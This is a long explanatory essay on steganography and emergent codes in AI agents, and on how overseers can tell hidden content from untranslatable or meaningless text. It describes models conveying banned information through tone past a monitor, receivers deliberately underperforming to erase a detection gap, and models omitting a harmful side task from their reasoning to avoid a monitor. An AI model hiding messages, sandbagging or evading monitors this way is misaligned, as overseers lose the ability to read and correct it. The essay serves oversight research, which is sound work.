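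Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, tried to translate such codes into English. A sender looked at a photograph and sent six symbols from an alphabet of 64. The receiver used them to pick out the photograph from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The receiver was right 80.2% of the time in the easiest version, where the other nine pictures were random, and 70.5% in the hardest, where all ten showed the same kind of thing, such as giraffes.

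The translation system learned from a large set of messages and a separate set of English captions for photographs, with no dictionary and no examples of messages paired with English. It was trained partly to recover a text after translating it into the other language and back. Levy and colleagues then compared the translated messages with five human captions for each photograph, using BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences two texts share.

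The codes from the different games scored between 6.1 and 9.2. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the system wasn't producing plausible captions regardless of the message. A separate measure of how well a text fits a picture gave 0.19 for the best translations, 0.29 for human captions and 0.15 for the untrained agents' messages. By that measure, the best translations were less than a third of the way from the untrained agents' messages to human captions. The translations usually named the main object or theme but missed the details.

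The rest of each message may still be translatable, because low scores here can reflect a weak translator. When Levy and colleagues used the same method to translate Chinese captions into English, it scored only 5.65, even though Chinese captions plainly have English translations. However, the method had fewer captions to learn from in that test.

The system also invented details, ending one translation with "and a mouse" when the picture had no mouse. Levy and colleagues think it had learned how long captions usually are and added words to reach that length. Someone who saw only the fluent English couldn't tell that the mouse didn't come from the message.

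A better test would be whether the receiver can still use the message after translation. Levy and colleagues suggest translating messages into English and back into the code, then using the receiver to measure how much of the original survives. If the receiver still picked the right photograph, the English would have preserved what it needed from the message, even if the translation looked nothing like a human caption.

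Each code would need its own translator. When Levy and colleagues trained the agents several times from different random starting points, how well the system translated the message for a given picture in one run barely predicted how well it did in another. This fits Chauhan and Bera's finding that agents from different training runs couldn't communicate with each other.

### Looking for human categories in a code

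In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) look for the meaning of individual symbols. Their program groups messages by some property of the pictures and finds positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. It then discards positions where the symbol is the same in all groups.

Suppose the messages for pictures with a circle are 7-2-4 and 7-5-4, and those for pictures with a square are 3-2-4 and 3-6-4. The first symbol is 7 for circles and 3 for squares, so we can translate an opening 7 as "circle". The last symbol is always 4, so it doesn't indicate the shape, and the middle one varies within each group. Vanderplaetse and colleagues report that their program finds relevant patterns of this kind in agents' messages. But it can only connect symbols to properties that researchers have listed,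 so it would not find the middle symbol's meaning if that symbol stood for something unlisted.

Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, found a partial match using a different method. Two agents had to reach a treasure on a 5×5 grid at the same time, and neither could see where the other was. At each step they could send one of four symbols. In one condition they developed their own code, and in the other a fixed rule chose the symbol based on the direction from the sender to the treasure. Agents with their own code needed 28.7 steps on average, compared with 43.2 under the fixed rule.

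Zhang then trained a classifier, known as a probe, to identify the sender's situation from its symbols. The probe was right 58% of the time for the agents' own code, compared with 25% for guessing, and 100% of the time for the fixed rule. The agents' code was clearly related to Zhang's categories but didn't match them exactly. The rest of the code could still be simple. A symbol that meant "wait for me", for example, would be easy to explain but might reveal little about the sender's situation.

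Being made to use a human-designed code slowed the agents down, and Zhang concludes from this that their thinking doesn't have the form of a language. A simpler explanation is that this particular code wasn't very useful for the task, and a better human-designed one might have done as well as the agents' own. The results also need checking, because Zhang reports that the four symbols in the agents' code had 2.6 bits of entropy, a measure of how varied they were, and the maximum for four symbols is 2 bits. Zhang also reports that two of the symbols made up 77% of use, which would lower the maximum to about 1.8 bits.

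### Signals that work without a shared meaning

A translator can also fail because the agents don't agree on the code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents take turns sending and receiving messages. The sender saw the state of the environment but not the receiver's action. Both learned only whether the action had earned a reward.

Two agents, A and B, have to open a window when it is hot and close it when it is cold. When A notices heat, it sends "zib", and B has learned to respond by opening the window. When B notices cold, it also sends "zib", and A has learned to respond by closing the window. Both always earn their reward. Yet if A received its own message about heat, it would close the window instead of opening it.

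In the experiments, the agents always reached the best possible reward, but they sometimes interpreted signals differently in this way. The disagreement did no harm until they met new partners. An agent that joined A and B would hear "zib" from one when it was hot and from the other when it was cold, and couldn't respond correctly to both. Kondylidis and colleagues found that agents with such misunderstandings could not coordinate successfully with newcomers. To ensure shared meanings, a group needed at least three agents that all interacted with each other.

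A monitor is in the same position as the newcomer. If it pools all the messages and looks for one meaning of "zib", it will find that the word appears with heat about as often as with cold, and may conclude that "zib" is noise or has a meaning too subtle for people to grasp. Two small dictionaries, one for each direction, would solve the problem. A failed translation may therefore come from assuming that every agent speaks the same language.

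People can easily describe the content of all these games, because researchers chose it. Shapes, windows and the position of a treasure give agents few chances to draw distinctions that people don't make, however strange the agents' symbols look. Photographs give them more, because they contain far more detail. Levy and colleagues suspect that agents who had to tell one giraffe from another relied on features such as the camera angle, the background or the animal's size. The researchers' translator learned English from captions, which seldom mention such features, so it might well miss them. But anyone who knew what to look for could describe them in a few words.

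## Measuring what the receiver understands and an outsider does not

Neither a failed translation nor a message's appearance shows why the message is unreadable. A good cipher's output looks random, but so may a code that two agents happened to settle on in training. Good steganography looks ordinary, as Alice's evenly balanced greetings did. A sender can also hide information without altering any text, by choosing which of several ordinary messages to send.

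*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) explains that imperfect hiding leaves statistical traces that add up over many messages. A monitor can use these traces only if it has a sample of harmless messages, and nobody has one for AI reasoning. For agents that use tools, the sample would have to cover more than text, because a capable model can change its wording, timing and actions as it goes along, according to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026).

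Researchers often ask another model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that hidden content can look normal and that odd text can be harmless. They propose looking at how the message affects the receiver's behavior. In Simmons's prisoners' problem, two prisoners hide a plan in letters that the warden reads, because they want to escape. A warden who can't find the plan in the letters to Bob may still notice that Bob behaves like someone who has one.

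### Usable information

The same facts can be useful in one form and useless in another. A weather report in French contains everything that an English version would, but it doesn't help someone who reads only English. Usable information measures how much a message helps a particular class of readers with a particular task:

usable information = best score with the message − best score without it

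The score can be anything the auditor cares about, such as the percentage of correct answers. "Best" means the best that any reader in the class could do. A reader can ignore the message, so usable information is never negative. Translating the French report adds no facts, but it increases the usable information for English readers. Computation can therefore create information by this measure, but not in Claude Shannon's classical theory.

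Anwar and colleagues calculate this quantity for two readers. One is the receiver. The other is the sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The difference is the steganographic gap:

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap ÷ receiver's gain = 1 − (sentinel's gain ÷ receiver's gain)

Suppose the power-grid receiver has to decide whether to reroute power. Without the message, both it and the sentinel are right 50% of the time. With the message, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The receiver gains 40 points and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 35 points. The normalised gap is 35 ÷ 40 = 0.875, which means the sentinel's gain in accuracy is seven eighths smaller than the receiver's. This figure is not the probability that the sender is hiding something.

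The normalised gap can be large even when a message barely helps the receiver. If the receiver gains one percentage point and the sentinel gains none, the normalised gap is 1, the same as if the receiver had gone from 50% to 100%. An auditor should therefore look at both the normalised and unnormalised gaps.

Neither version measures how much text is hidden. A single hidden bit that tells the receiver whether to reroute can produce a large gap, while a long hidden serial number unrelated to the task produces none. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage because the measure responds most to the hidden content that matters most.

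The measure also applies to the warden's original problem, if the task is to tell whether a note contains a signal. Suppose half of all notes do, and Bob always knows which. Innocent notes open with "Hi" half the time, and signalling notes three quarters of the time. The warden's best strategy is to accuse Alice whenever a note opens with "Hi", which is right 62.5% of the time. He does 12.5 percentage points better than guessing and Bob does 50 points better, so the normalised gap is (50 − 12.5) / 50 = 0.75. If the two kinds of note looked exactly alike, the gap would be 1.

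### Ciphers, codebooks and a secret input

Anwar and colleagues began by simulating hidden reasoning. A Qwen model wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coin-tracking puzzles, then had to answer immediately with that reasoning in view. A copy of the same model acted as the sentinel and saw the reasoning with each word having a certain chance of being encoded in rot13. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0, when no words were encoded, to 1, when all were. This shows that the measure tracks how much the sentinel can't read, but the receiver saw the plain text and so didn't have to decode anything.

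In a more realistic test, they trained small models to track a coin using codewords. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another had two words for each side, "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. A third learned no codewords. Each could serve as the receiver of its own reasoning or as the sentinel for another model's:

| Receiver's codewords | Sentinel's codewords | Normalised gap |
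|---|---|---|
| Sun, East, Moon, West | none | 0.92 |
| Sun, Moon | none | 0.70 |
| Sun, East, Moon, West | Sun, Moon | 0.29 |

When a model served as its own sentinel, the gap was about zero. The sentinel faced two unfamiliar words in both of the lower rows, but the gaps were very different. A sentinel that knows "Sun" and "Moon" can probably work out "East" and "West" from context, while one that knows no codewords doesn't have those clues. Auditors therefore have to measure how much a sentinel understands rather than estimate it by counting the words it doesn't know.

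Sentinels also did better when they reasoned for longer. Anwar and colleagues made two ordinary Qwen models keep reasoning about the Sun-and-Moon text by adding the word "Wait" whenever they would have stopped. With more tokens, the sentinels worked out more often that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, and the gap shrank.

In the hardest test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and secretly make its program misbehave on one input. The auditing task was to name that input from the ciphered reasoning. After 6,000 training examples, the normalised gap was 0.20 with ordinary GPT-4.1 as the sentinel, 0.30 with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.35 with GPT-5-mini and 1.00 with GPT-5.

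Anwar and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 sentinels did well because they are related to the receiver and may represent the cipher's patterns in similar ways. A simpler explanation may be that the cipher left numbers unchanged and the secret inputs were mostly numbers. Anwar and colleagues excluded texts in which the whole secret appeared openly, but a sentinel could still have pieced it together from visible numbers without decoding the words.

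GPT-5 frequently returned an empty answer, even when the instructions described the task as decoding. Anwar and colleagues suspect that its safety training discourages it from processing disguised text. An empty answer counts as a failure to find the secret, so a sentinel that doesn't attempt the task produces the same gap as one that can't read the message. GPT-5's score of 1.00 therefore doesn't show that it couldn't read the cipher.

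### Loan decisions carried by tone

The gap can also be zero when a message carries information its sender was supposed to leave out. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a language model reviewed invented loan applications. The model first summarised each application for a later decision-maker, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality.

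In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged more than 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor.

The summaries conveyed applicants' nationality through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, and the right answer was to approve her application, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only her nationality, to English, and the new summary included a warning that she had very little disposable income. Changing applicants' nationalities in this way also sharply reduced the model's score,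 which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues call this steganography, but it is doubtful that the model wrote this way because of the monitor. In one run they accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for discussing nationality. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think it already tended not to mention nationality before this training. If so, the case does not meet the fourth condition for deliberate concealment, that the message is written this way because doing so keeps the monitor from understanding it.

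Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen model. It didn't discover the trick by itself, so they first trained it to write warmly about Welsh applicants and coldly about English ones. The sentinel was the same model before any of this training. Given the summary, the receiver and the sentinel each predicted the right decision about 88% of the time. The sentinel could use the tone as well as the receiver could, because a reader doesn't need a key to notice that a summary is unfavourable.

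The normalised gap in this test was −1.00, although the sentinel and the receiver both finished at 88%. The receiver gained 11 points from the summary, so the sentinel must have gained about 22, from a starting score about 11 points lower. The negative gap reflects that lower start and may not mean that the sentinel read the summaries better. A sentinel that starts higher than the receiver can produce a positive gap in the same way. In the power-grid example, if a sentinel scored 70% without the message and 90% with it, the gap would be 20 points even though it finished level with the receiver. The gap is easiest to interpret when both readers start from the same score.

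Anwar and colleagues conclude that any capable model could read the tone. They tested only a model closely related to the receiver, but a result from Farquhar and colleagues supports their conclusion. Farquhar's team rewarded a summariser according to the decisions of a separate model that they didn't train. The summariser also learned to convey nationality through tone, and the separate model's decisions changed accordingly.

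When Anwar and colleagues instead asked the two readers for the applicant's nationality, the summary helped neither the receiver nor the sentinel. Both could tell from the tone whether to approve the loan, but not why the summary had that tone. Someone who read the summaries could therefore predict the decisions without knowing that nationality determined them. Measuring the gap between the two readers doesn't reveal this cause, but changing the nationality and comparing the summaries does.

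Farquhar and colleagues also looked for a private code by giving the model's summaries to an untrained reader during training. At first, the model did only slightly better than this reader. Its advantage later grew to about half of its reward, which Anwar and colleagues interpret as a switch from a public code to a private one. However, a second model also ended up with an advantage of about 50%, although it wrote neutral summaries. Farquhar and colleagues had trained it with a method that doesn't reward the summary for its effect on the later decision. Its advantage came from having learned to make good loan decisions. A private code is still a plausible explanation for the first model, but its advantage could partly come from the same kind of skill.

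### What stronger sentinels can rule out

Anwar and colleagues say that a positive gap doesn't show whether the sender hid content on purpose or the content is merely too difficult for the sentinel. In their example, nothing is hidden. A sender transmits 0 or 1, and random noise shifts the number up or down. The receiver guesses 1 whenever the number that arrives is above one half, and is right about 69% of the time. The sentinel is so limited that it always guesses 1, which is right 50% of the time. The 19-point gap exists only because the sentinel can't do the task.

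Real models can differ in the same way. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that strong models can make almost full use of compact reasoning written by another model, while weaker ones sometimes fail to give an answer that the text already states.

An unfamiliar style can also make a competent sentinel look weak. In a further experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to mark loan summaries in six different ways, including the choice of capital or small letters in the headings. The receiver was always right. The sentinel had learned from ordinary summaries, which were short lists, and was right on 68.2% of those. On the long summaries with marked headings, it approved almost everyone and was right 47.8% of the time. When it rewrote each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%. This cut its gap with the receiver from about 52 points to 35, so a third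 of the original gap was unrelated to the hidden mark.

The receiver's gain can also mislead, because it may not come from the message's content. Extra tokens can help a model compute even when they carry no content, as *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains. If the receiver has learned to use a string of filler this way and the sentinel hasn't, the receiver will gain more even though there is nothing to decode. To check for this, an auditor can give the receiver a different string of the same length.

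Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities to find out whether a sentinel is too weak. If the gap persists even with very capable ones, they consider that stronger evidence of steganography. The comparison is useful if the auditor also checks that the sentinels attempt the task. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.1, but its empty answers made the gap larger.

Suppose the auditor has done all this for the power grid. Three sentinels match or beat the receiver on every plainly written message, and they answer every question. With the unreadable message, they score 55%, 57% and 58%, while the receiver scores 90%. The auditor can be fairly sure that the sentinels don't fail for lack of general ability.

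But either of the grid agents' codes could produce the same numbers. If the agents used a fresh random shift for each letter of "the audit starts Monday", no sentinel, however capable, could decode it without the key. KQZEM could be just as unreadable to the sentinels, although nobody has hidden anything. The agents learned in training to connect that string with a certain pattern in the meter readings, and the sentinels didn't go through that training. Even a sentinel that could recognise the pattern couldn't tell from the string alone that KQZEM refers to it. Comparing the receiver with stronger sentinels therefore doesn't rule out a private alien code.

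A private code for ordinary content would also produce a gap between what the receiver and an outsider understand. Chauhan and Bera's vehicles did far better with their own observer than with one from another training run, although the messages only had to name one of four sectors. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (2026) explains that researchers who study cooperation between agents use this kind of difference to measure how private a convention is. It also notes that Anwar and colleagues tested the steganographic gap only on models that communicate with themselves. Anwar and colleagues describe the extension to separate agents as trivial, and the calculation would be the same. But agents that train together often develop arbitrary conventions, so large gaps between separate agents may be common even when no one is hiding anything.

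A small gap also does not mean that people could understand the message. Suppose an auditor gives a sentinel thousands of past grid messages along with the meter readings, and the sentinel learns when KQZEM appears. The gap would shrink to almost nothing, but the engineers would understand the signal no better than before.

Anwar and colleagues suggest that auditors who care about human oversight could use people, or models that understand about as much as people do, as the sentinel. A message would then count as steganographic if it carried useful information that people couldn't access. This is a sensible measure of how much human overseers are missing. But KQZEM would also count as steganographic, so the label would no longer suggest deliberate concealment.

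### Choosing the task and the moment

The gap also depends on what the auditor asks. Anwar and colleagues inserted remarks such as "I am in evaluation mode" into some of the mathematical reasoning and encoded the words in rot13, which leaves digits unchanged. When they asked for the answer to the problem, the gap stayed near zero because the sentinel could follow the numbers. When they asked whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply as they encoded more of the words.

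A longer list of tasks helps, but no finite list catches everything. Anwar and colleagues prove that a sender can always hide something that produces no gap on any listed task, such as the result of an unrelated coin flip. The proof also shows that hidden content must be useless for every task on the list to escape detection, so each task the auditor adds can only reduce what the sender can hide.

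The engineers can choose a good task for KQZEM without knowing what the signal means. They can score whether the receiver prevents failures. If they instead asked both models whether a storm was coming, they might find no gap, because the signal isn't about storms.

The test must also include whatever the receiver needs in order to act on the message. Suppose a maintenance light in the control room is on half the time, at random. The hidden message says only whether the answer to "reroute?" matches the answer to "is the light on?" In a test that leaves out the light, the receiver can decode the message perfectly and still be right about rerouting only half the time, so the test shows no gap between the receiver and an outsider. In the control room, the receiver is right every time. Anwar and colleagues warn that a model's sense of whether it is being tested could play the same role as the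 light.

Some messages have no effect until later. A warning that the audit starts on Monday may not change how the agents behave on Friday, so a test on Friday would show no gap between what the receiver and an outsider understand. Anwar and colleagues regard such delays as the main weakness of their approach.

Auditors must also be able to give both readers the same message, which is straightforward for text. In a system such as LatentMAS, where one model passes its internal memory to another, a sentinel of a different design can't process the message, so its failure doesn't show whether the models are hiding anything. An exact copy of the receiving model could process the message, but it would use it as well as the receiver does, so the gap would be zero even though people can't read what the models exchange.

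Finally, a receiver that knows about the test may deliberately do badly. If the grid receiver answers correctly 55% of the time when it could manage 90%, it matches the sentinel's score and the gap disappears. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than it sounds. A receiver that ignored its own reasoning completely would attract attention, so it has to aim for the sentinel's score. The auditor can make that harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels at once. The auditor can also compare the receiver's test results with its ordinary work. A receiver that makes the right decision 90% of the time in the control room but 55% of the time in the test gives the auditor a reason to investigate, regardless of the gap.

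## Tests that separate hiding from untranslatability

When a receiver gets much more from a message than an outsider does, an overseer still has to find out why. The sender may be hiding content that could be stated plainly, or the message may refer to a category that people lack. It may also be residue, meaning leftovers from training, filler and shorthand. Residue is probably the most common of the three, and it neither hides anything nor refers to anything unfamiliar.

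Deliberate concealment and untranslatability predict different things about when the message changes, what the sender loses by writing plainly, how readers come to understand the message, and the sender's internal states and training. An overseer can test each prediction, but any of the tests can mislead her.

### Giving the sender something to hide

A sender that uses a code to get past a monitor has little reason to use it when nobody is reading or when it has no secret. An overseer can give the sender the same tasks under different conditions and count the odd messages in each. The power-grid agents, for example, might handle identical faults with and without an announced monitor, and with and without an upcoming audit. If they are hiding their plans, strings such as WIIBZ should be most common when there is both a monitor and an audit. If KQZEM marks a pattern in the meter readings, it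 should appear whenever the pattern does, no matter who is reading. Residue such as QQQQQ, which the agents send out of habit, should be equally common in every condition.

1a3orn made a rough comparison of this kind for o3. The word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning about science puzzles as in normal human text, and 6,943 times as frequent in its reasoning about alignment puzzles, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If "marinade" helped to hide something, o3 should have used it more on alignment puzzles, where people are more likely to check its reasoning, but it used the word about 17% less there. 1a3orn concludes that o3 probably doesn't use "marinade", or many of its other odd words, to obscure its reasoning.

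If models used odd words to hide things, we'd also expect fewer odd words from models trained only on mathematics, where nothing leads a model to consider who might be reading. 1a3orn thinks these models probably don't use fewer, but gives no figures.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because o3 may have expected a reader on both kinds of puzzle, and the puzzles differed in subject as well as in the likelihood of a check. A sender can also conceal its messages all the time. For example, a grid agent could send one encrypted message every hour, filling it with random letters when it has no news, so that its messages look the same before an audit as at any other time. 1a3orn calls this "consistent Glomarization", after the practice of giving the same non-answer whether or not there is a secret, and thinks o3 would have to be extremely good at it to produce these figures. Finding no change is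 therefore good evidence against careless concealment, but only weak evidence against the careful kind.

A model can also start using more odd words for innocent reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex used more non-Latin words when it got stuck in loops. If o3 had got stuck more often on alignment puzzles, it might have used more odd words there without hiding anything. The overseer therefore needs tasks that are equally hard and differ only in what the sender has to hide.

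### Making the sender write plainly

If the grid agents have to write in plain English, they can still give the full warning about the audit, because "the audit starts Monday" means the same thing as the cipher. They have no English replacement for KQZEM, so the receiver should prevent fewer failures without it. Removing residue should not affect performance if the residue has no function, but should reduce it slightly if the sender uses filler to gain time for computation or shorthand to save space.

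DeepSeek measured a loss in performance of this kind when it rewarded its models for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a test on a smaller model with 7 billion weights, which started from the same examples as R1. The model's language stayed consistent throughout training with the reward, but it mixed languages more and more without it. The rewarded model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

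Such a small loss gives little support to the idea that the mixed text carried content no single human language could express. But the reward depends only on which language the words belong to. o3's "vantage illusions parted illusions" is entirely in English and would get the full reward. DeepSeek therefore measured how much a model loses by staying in one language, and it may lose more if it also has to make sense throughout.

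Some of the loss in accuracy may also come from the language the model has to use. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model rewarded for answering in the language of the question. Without this reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English, which an English reader could have followed easily. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found a similar drift during reinforcement learning, in which a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its original training text. A monitor who reads only Swahili might mistake this switch to the model's strongest language for evasion.

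Requiring plain messages can also make the receiver do worse when a sender is hiding something, because the sender may leave the secret out. If the agents' plain messages never mention the audit, the receiver won't prepare for it, and its failure will look as if the cipher had carried something untranslatable. The overseer could reward the sender whenever the receiver succeeds with a plain message, which gives the sender a reason to state everything it can. But that reward also favours a sender that hides the secret inside plain-looking text, so the test could encourage concealment.

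The result also depends on how long the plain message may be. Suppose the receiver prevents 90% of failures with the code, 60% with a plain message of 20 words and 88% with a plain message of 500 words. Almost all the content can be expressed in English, but 20 words are too few. If the overseer had tried only the 20-word limit, she might have concluded that a third of the benefit could not be conveyed in human language.

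### Supplying a key or more examples

Another approach is to help the reader and see how quickly understanding improves. The right key makes a simple cipher readable at once, while engineers who study KQZEM should only gradually get better at predicting it. Neither a key nor more examples will help with QQQQQ. Shorthand falls in between, because explaining one abbreviation makes it clear but doesn't help with the others.

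The overseer has to score readers on messages that they didn't use to find the key, because a false key is easy to find for a short message. The shifts 4, 15, 20, 10 and 13 turn WIIBZ into "storm", which might seem a plausible topic for grid agents. But the same shifts turn the next group, GJXTY, into "CUDJL". The correct shifts turn all four groups into sensible text.

It also helps to check that a message varies before trying to decode it. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it found long rows of dots in the model's reasoning. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every row contained exactly 16 dots. A number that is almost always the same can carry almost no information, so the row lengths probably contain no code. But the count is uncertain because METR had cut some of the dots for brevity.

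Slow progress in decoding messages doesn't prove that their content is alien. Capone's dictionary for the coloured-grid code was almost useless for messages about two-step rules, although people can easily describe those rules. Sudden progress doesn't prove that anyone was hiding something either, since the signal that meant "an odd number of attributes is present" became clear all at once without a secret key.

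### Unspoken words inside the sender

If a sender is hiding the date of an audit, some part of its internal state probably represents that date. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a way to look for such content. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later in the text.

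To build the lens, they calculate how a very small change to an activation in one layer would alter the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts, which gives a table of numbers *J* for each layer. They then score every token in the vocabulary for an activation *h*:

word scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Here "norm" rescales the result, and *W* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into word scores.

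The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one text. Suppose an activation raises the score of "audit" by 3, 2 and 1 in three texts, and changes the score of "Monday" by +4, −4 and 0. The average effect is 2 for "audit" and 0 for "Monday", so the lens lists "audit" and leaves out "Monday".

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done". In a model disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When Claude recognised that it was in a test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, though it didn't always say so in its output.

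Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences, although those sentences can contain false claims. Anthropic explains that nobody can directly check what an activation encodes, so researchers judge the descriptions by how well the activation can be reconstructed from them. The model that writes the descriptions and the model that reads them train together, so in principle they could develop a private code that stores information in the wording. One way to check for such a code would be to reword the description before the reconstruction.

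For the audit message, the overseer would look for words such as "audit" that appear inside the sender but not in its visible text. Finding one wouldn't be enough to show concealment, because models leave a great deal unsaid without hiding it, as Claude did when it counted to five without writing "halfway".

Omission can matter a great deal, but it differs from encoding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a model had to complete a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for the earlier Opus 4.5. In most cases, then, Opus 4.6's reasoning didn't refer to the task, so the monitor had no code to break. Anthropic says the model may also have learned to refer to the task in ways that looked less suspicious.

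The overseer therefore has to connect the unspoken word to the message. Gurnee and colleagues can exchange two words inside an activation by swapping how strongly it points towards each and leaving the rest unchanged. If the overseer replaces "audit" with "storm" inside the grid sender, and the cipher text changes and the receiver starts to prepare for a storm, the original message was carrying "audit".

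She learns much less from failing to find a word, and an empty list is not a sign of alien content. The basic lens covers only concepts that match a single token, so it may miss a phrase such as "power failure", although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. The lists are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the model's layers. The lens also misses most of the model's features. According to Anthropic, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts when researchers blocked all the activity that the lens picks up.

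### Internal states that resist a label

The lens can find only content that is already tied to a word, which also limits its use on alien content. Pierucci and colleagues argue that even a model that tried to report everything about its internal state might have no human concept to report it with. It might be able to list which inputs activate a representation and describe what the representation does, but not explain what the representation means.

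They suggest looking for three signs instead. The internal structure has to be reproducible, appearing again across a defined set of contexts. It has to be causally active, so that changing it changes what the model computes or does. And attempts to describe it in words have to give weak or unstable results while the structure itself stays the same.

Researchers can test causal activity by setting the internal variable *Z* themselves and measuring an outcome *Y*. The variable matters if

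P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

where "do" means that the researchers set the value and didn't merely observe it. Suppose they push the grid sender's state a certain distance in the direction they associate with KQZEM, and the receiver reroutes power 70% of the time instead of 20%. They then push it the same distance in a random direction, and the receiver reroutes power 22% of the time. The random push shows that the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the network.

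Removing the structure is a useful second check, but setting a variable to zero may not remove what it represents. On a scale where zero means "medium", for example, setting the variable to zero still conveys "medium". Pierucci and colleagues therefore want researchers to justify their choice of baseline value. They also recommend finding candidates on one set of data and testing them on another. If researchers test 1,000 useless candidates that each have a 5% chance of seeming to work, about 50 will.

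Pierucci and colleagues imagine an internal feature whose label might be unstable. It responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a surprising chord in a piece of music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes what a program does. One person might label the feature "surprise" and another "exception", and each label would fit some of the cases. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" would fit better, but perhaps still not exactly. If the same feature kept appearing and affecting the model in the same way while the labels shifted, it would be a candidate for an alien representation.

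Unstable labels are the weakest of the three marks, because they may only show that the labelling method is poor, and a better method may later give the feature a good name. A clear label also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and colleagues in which features that were easy to label had little effect on what the model computed. Pierucci and colleagues present the three marks as a programme for future research.

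### What training rewarded

Internal readouts can also help researchers trace odd behavior to the part of training that caused it. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic says natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible.

The training record is especially useful for judging whether a model learned to hide. Skaf and colleagues' coin-tracking model began to write R and L because it lost points for writing "Heads" and "Tails". An overseer who finds such a penalty has a good explanation for an odd code. If no reward ever depended on how the messages read, she has less reason to suspect hiding, because alien content and residue can both arise when a model earns points only for success.

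Anthropic tried to keep Opus 4.6's reasoning text out of its rewards, but a technical error let the text affect the reward in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The affected episodes came disproportionately late in training, and all involved requests for long reports on topics related to misuse. This was probably too little exposure to teach the model a general code, but a model might learn to be careful about what it writes on such topics.

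A model can also inherit habits from earlier models. Opus 4.6 began by imitating the reasoning of earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. Parts of the training for still earlier models could have penalised certain unwanted content in their reasoning. Anthropic suggests this may help explain why Opus 4.6 doesn't reliably mention the side task it is carrying out. The overseer therefore needs the training records of both the model and its predecessors.

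A model may plan around its monitor without ever being rewarded for it, so a training record with no such rewards doesn't rule out concealment. Finding such rewards doesn't show that a particular message is hiding anything, either. For example, OpenAI penalised its model for stating its plan, but the model's long attempts at programming problems may still have been an old habit.

### Rewording the reasoning

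Researchers can also check whether a model's exact wording matters, whatever its training record looks like. Word choices that readers hardly notice can carry hidden information. A commenter on 1a3orn's post points out that a model can call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. One choice among eight words can carry three bits, so two such choices could specify any letter of the alphabet. Researchers can remove the hidden letter by replacing the words with synonyms chosen without regard to the code.

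Roger (2025), in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, used this idea to test an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

1. He collected 10,000 correct pieces of the model's reasoning about mathematics.
2. He had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them.
3. He trained one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the original reasoning and another copy on the paraphrases.
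4. He compared how well the two copies solved new mathematics problems.

If the original wording had carried hidden steps, the copy that learned from the paraphrases should have done worse, but the two copies performed almost equally well. Roger also trained models to write nothing or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, and both did poorly. So the reasoning was useful, and paraphrasing preserved most of what made it useful.

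Anthropic repeated the comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 with 11,000 pieces of reasoning and again found very similar performance, this time on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. It used a version of the model from before the end of training, but expects that any code would have emerged gradually and been visible by then.

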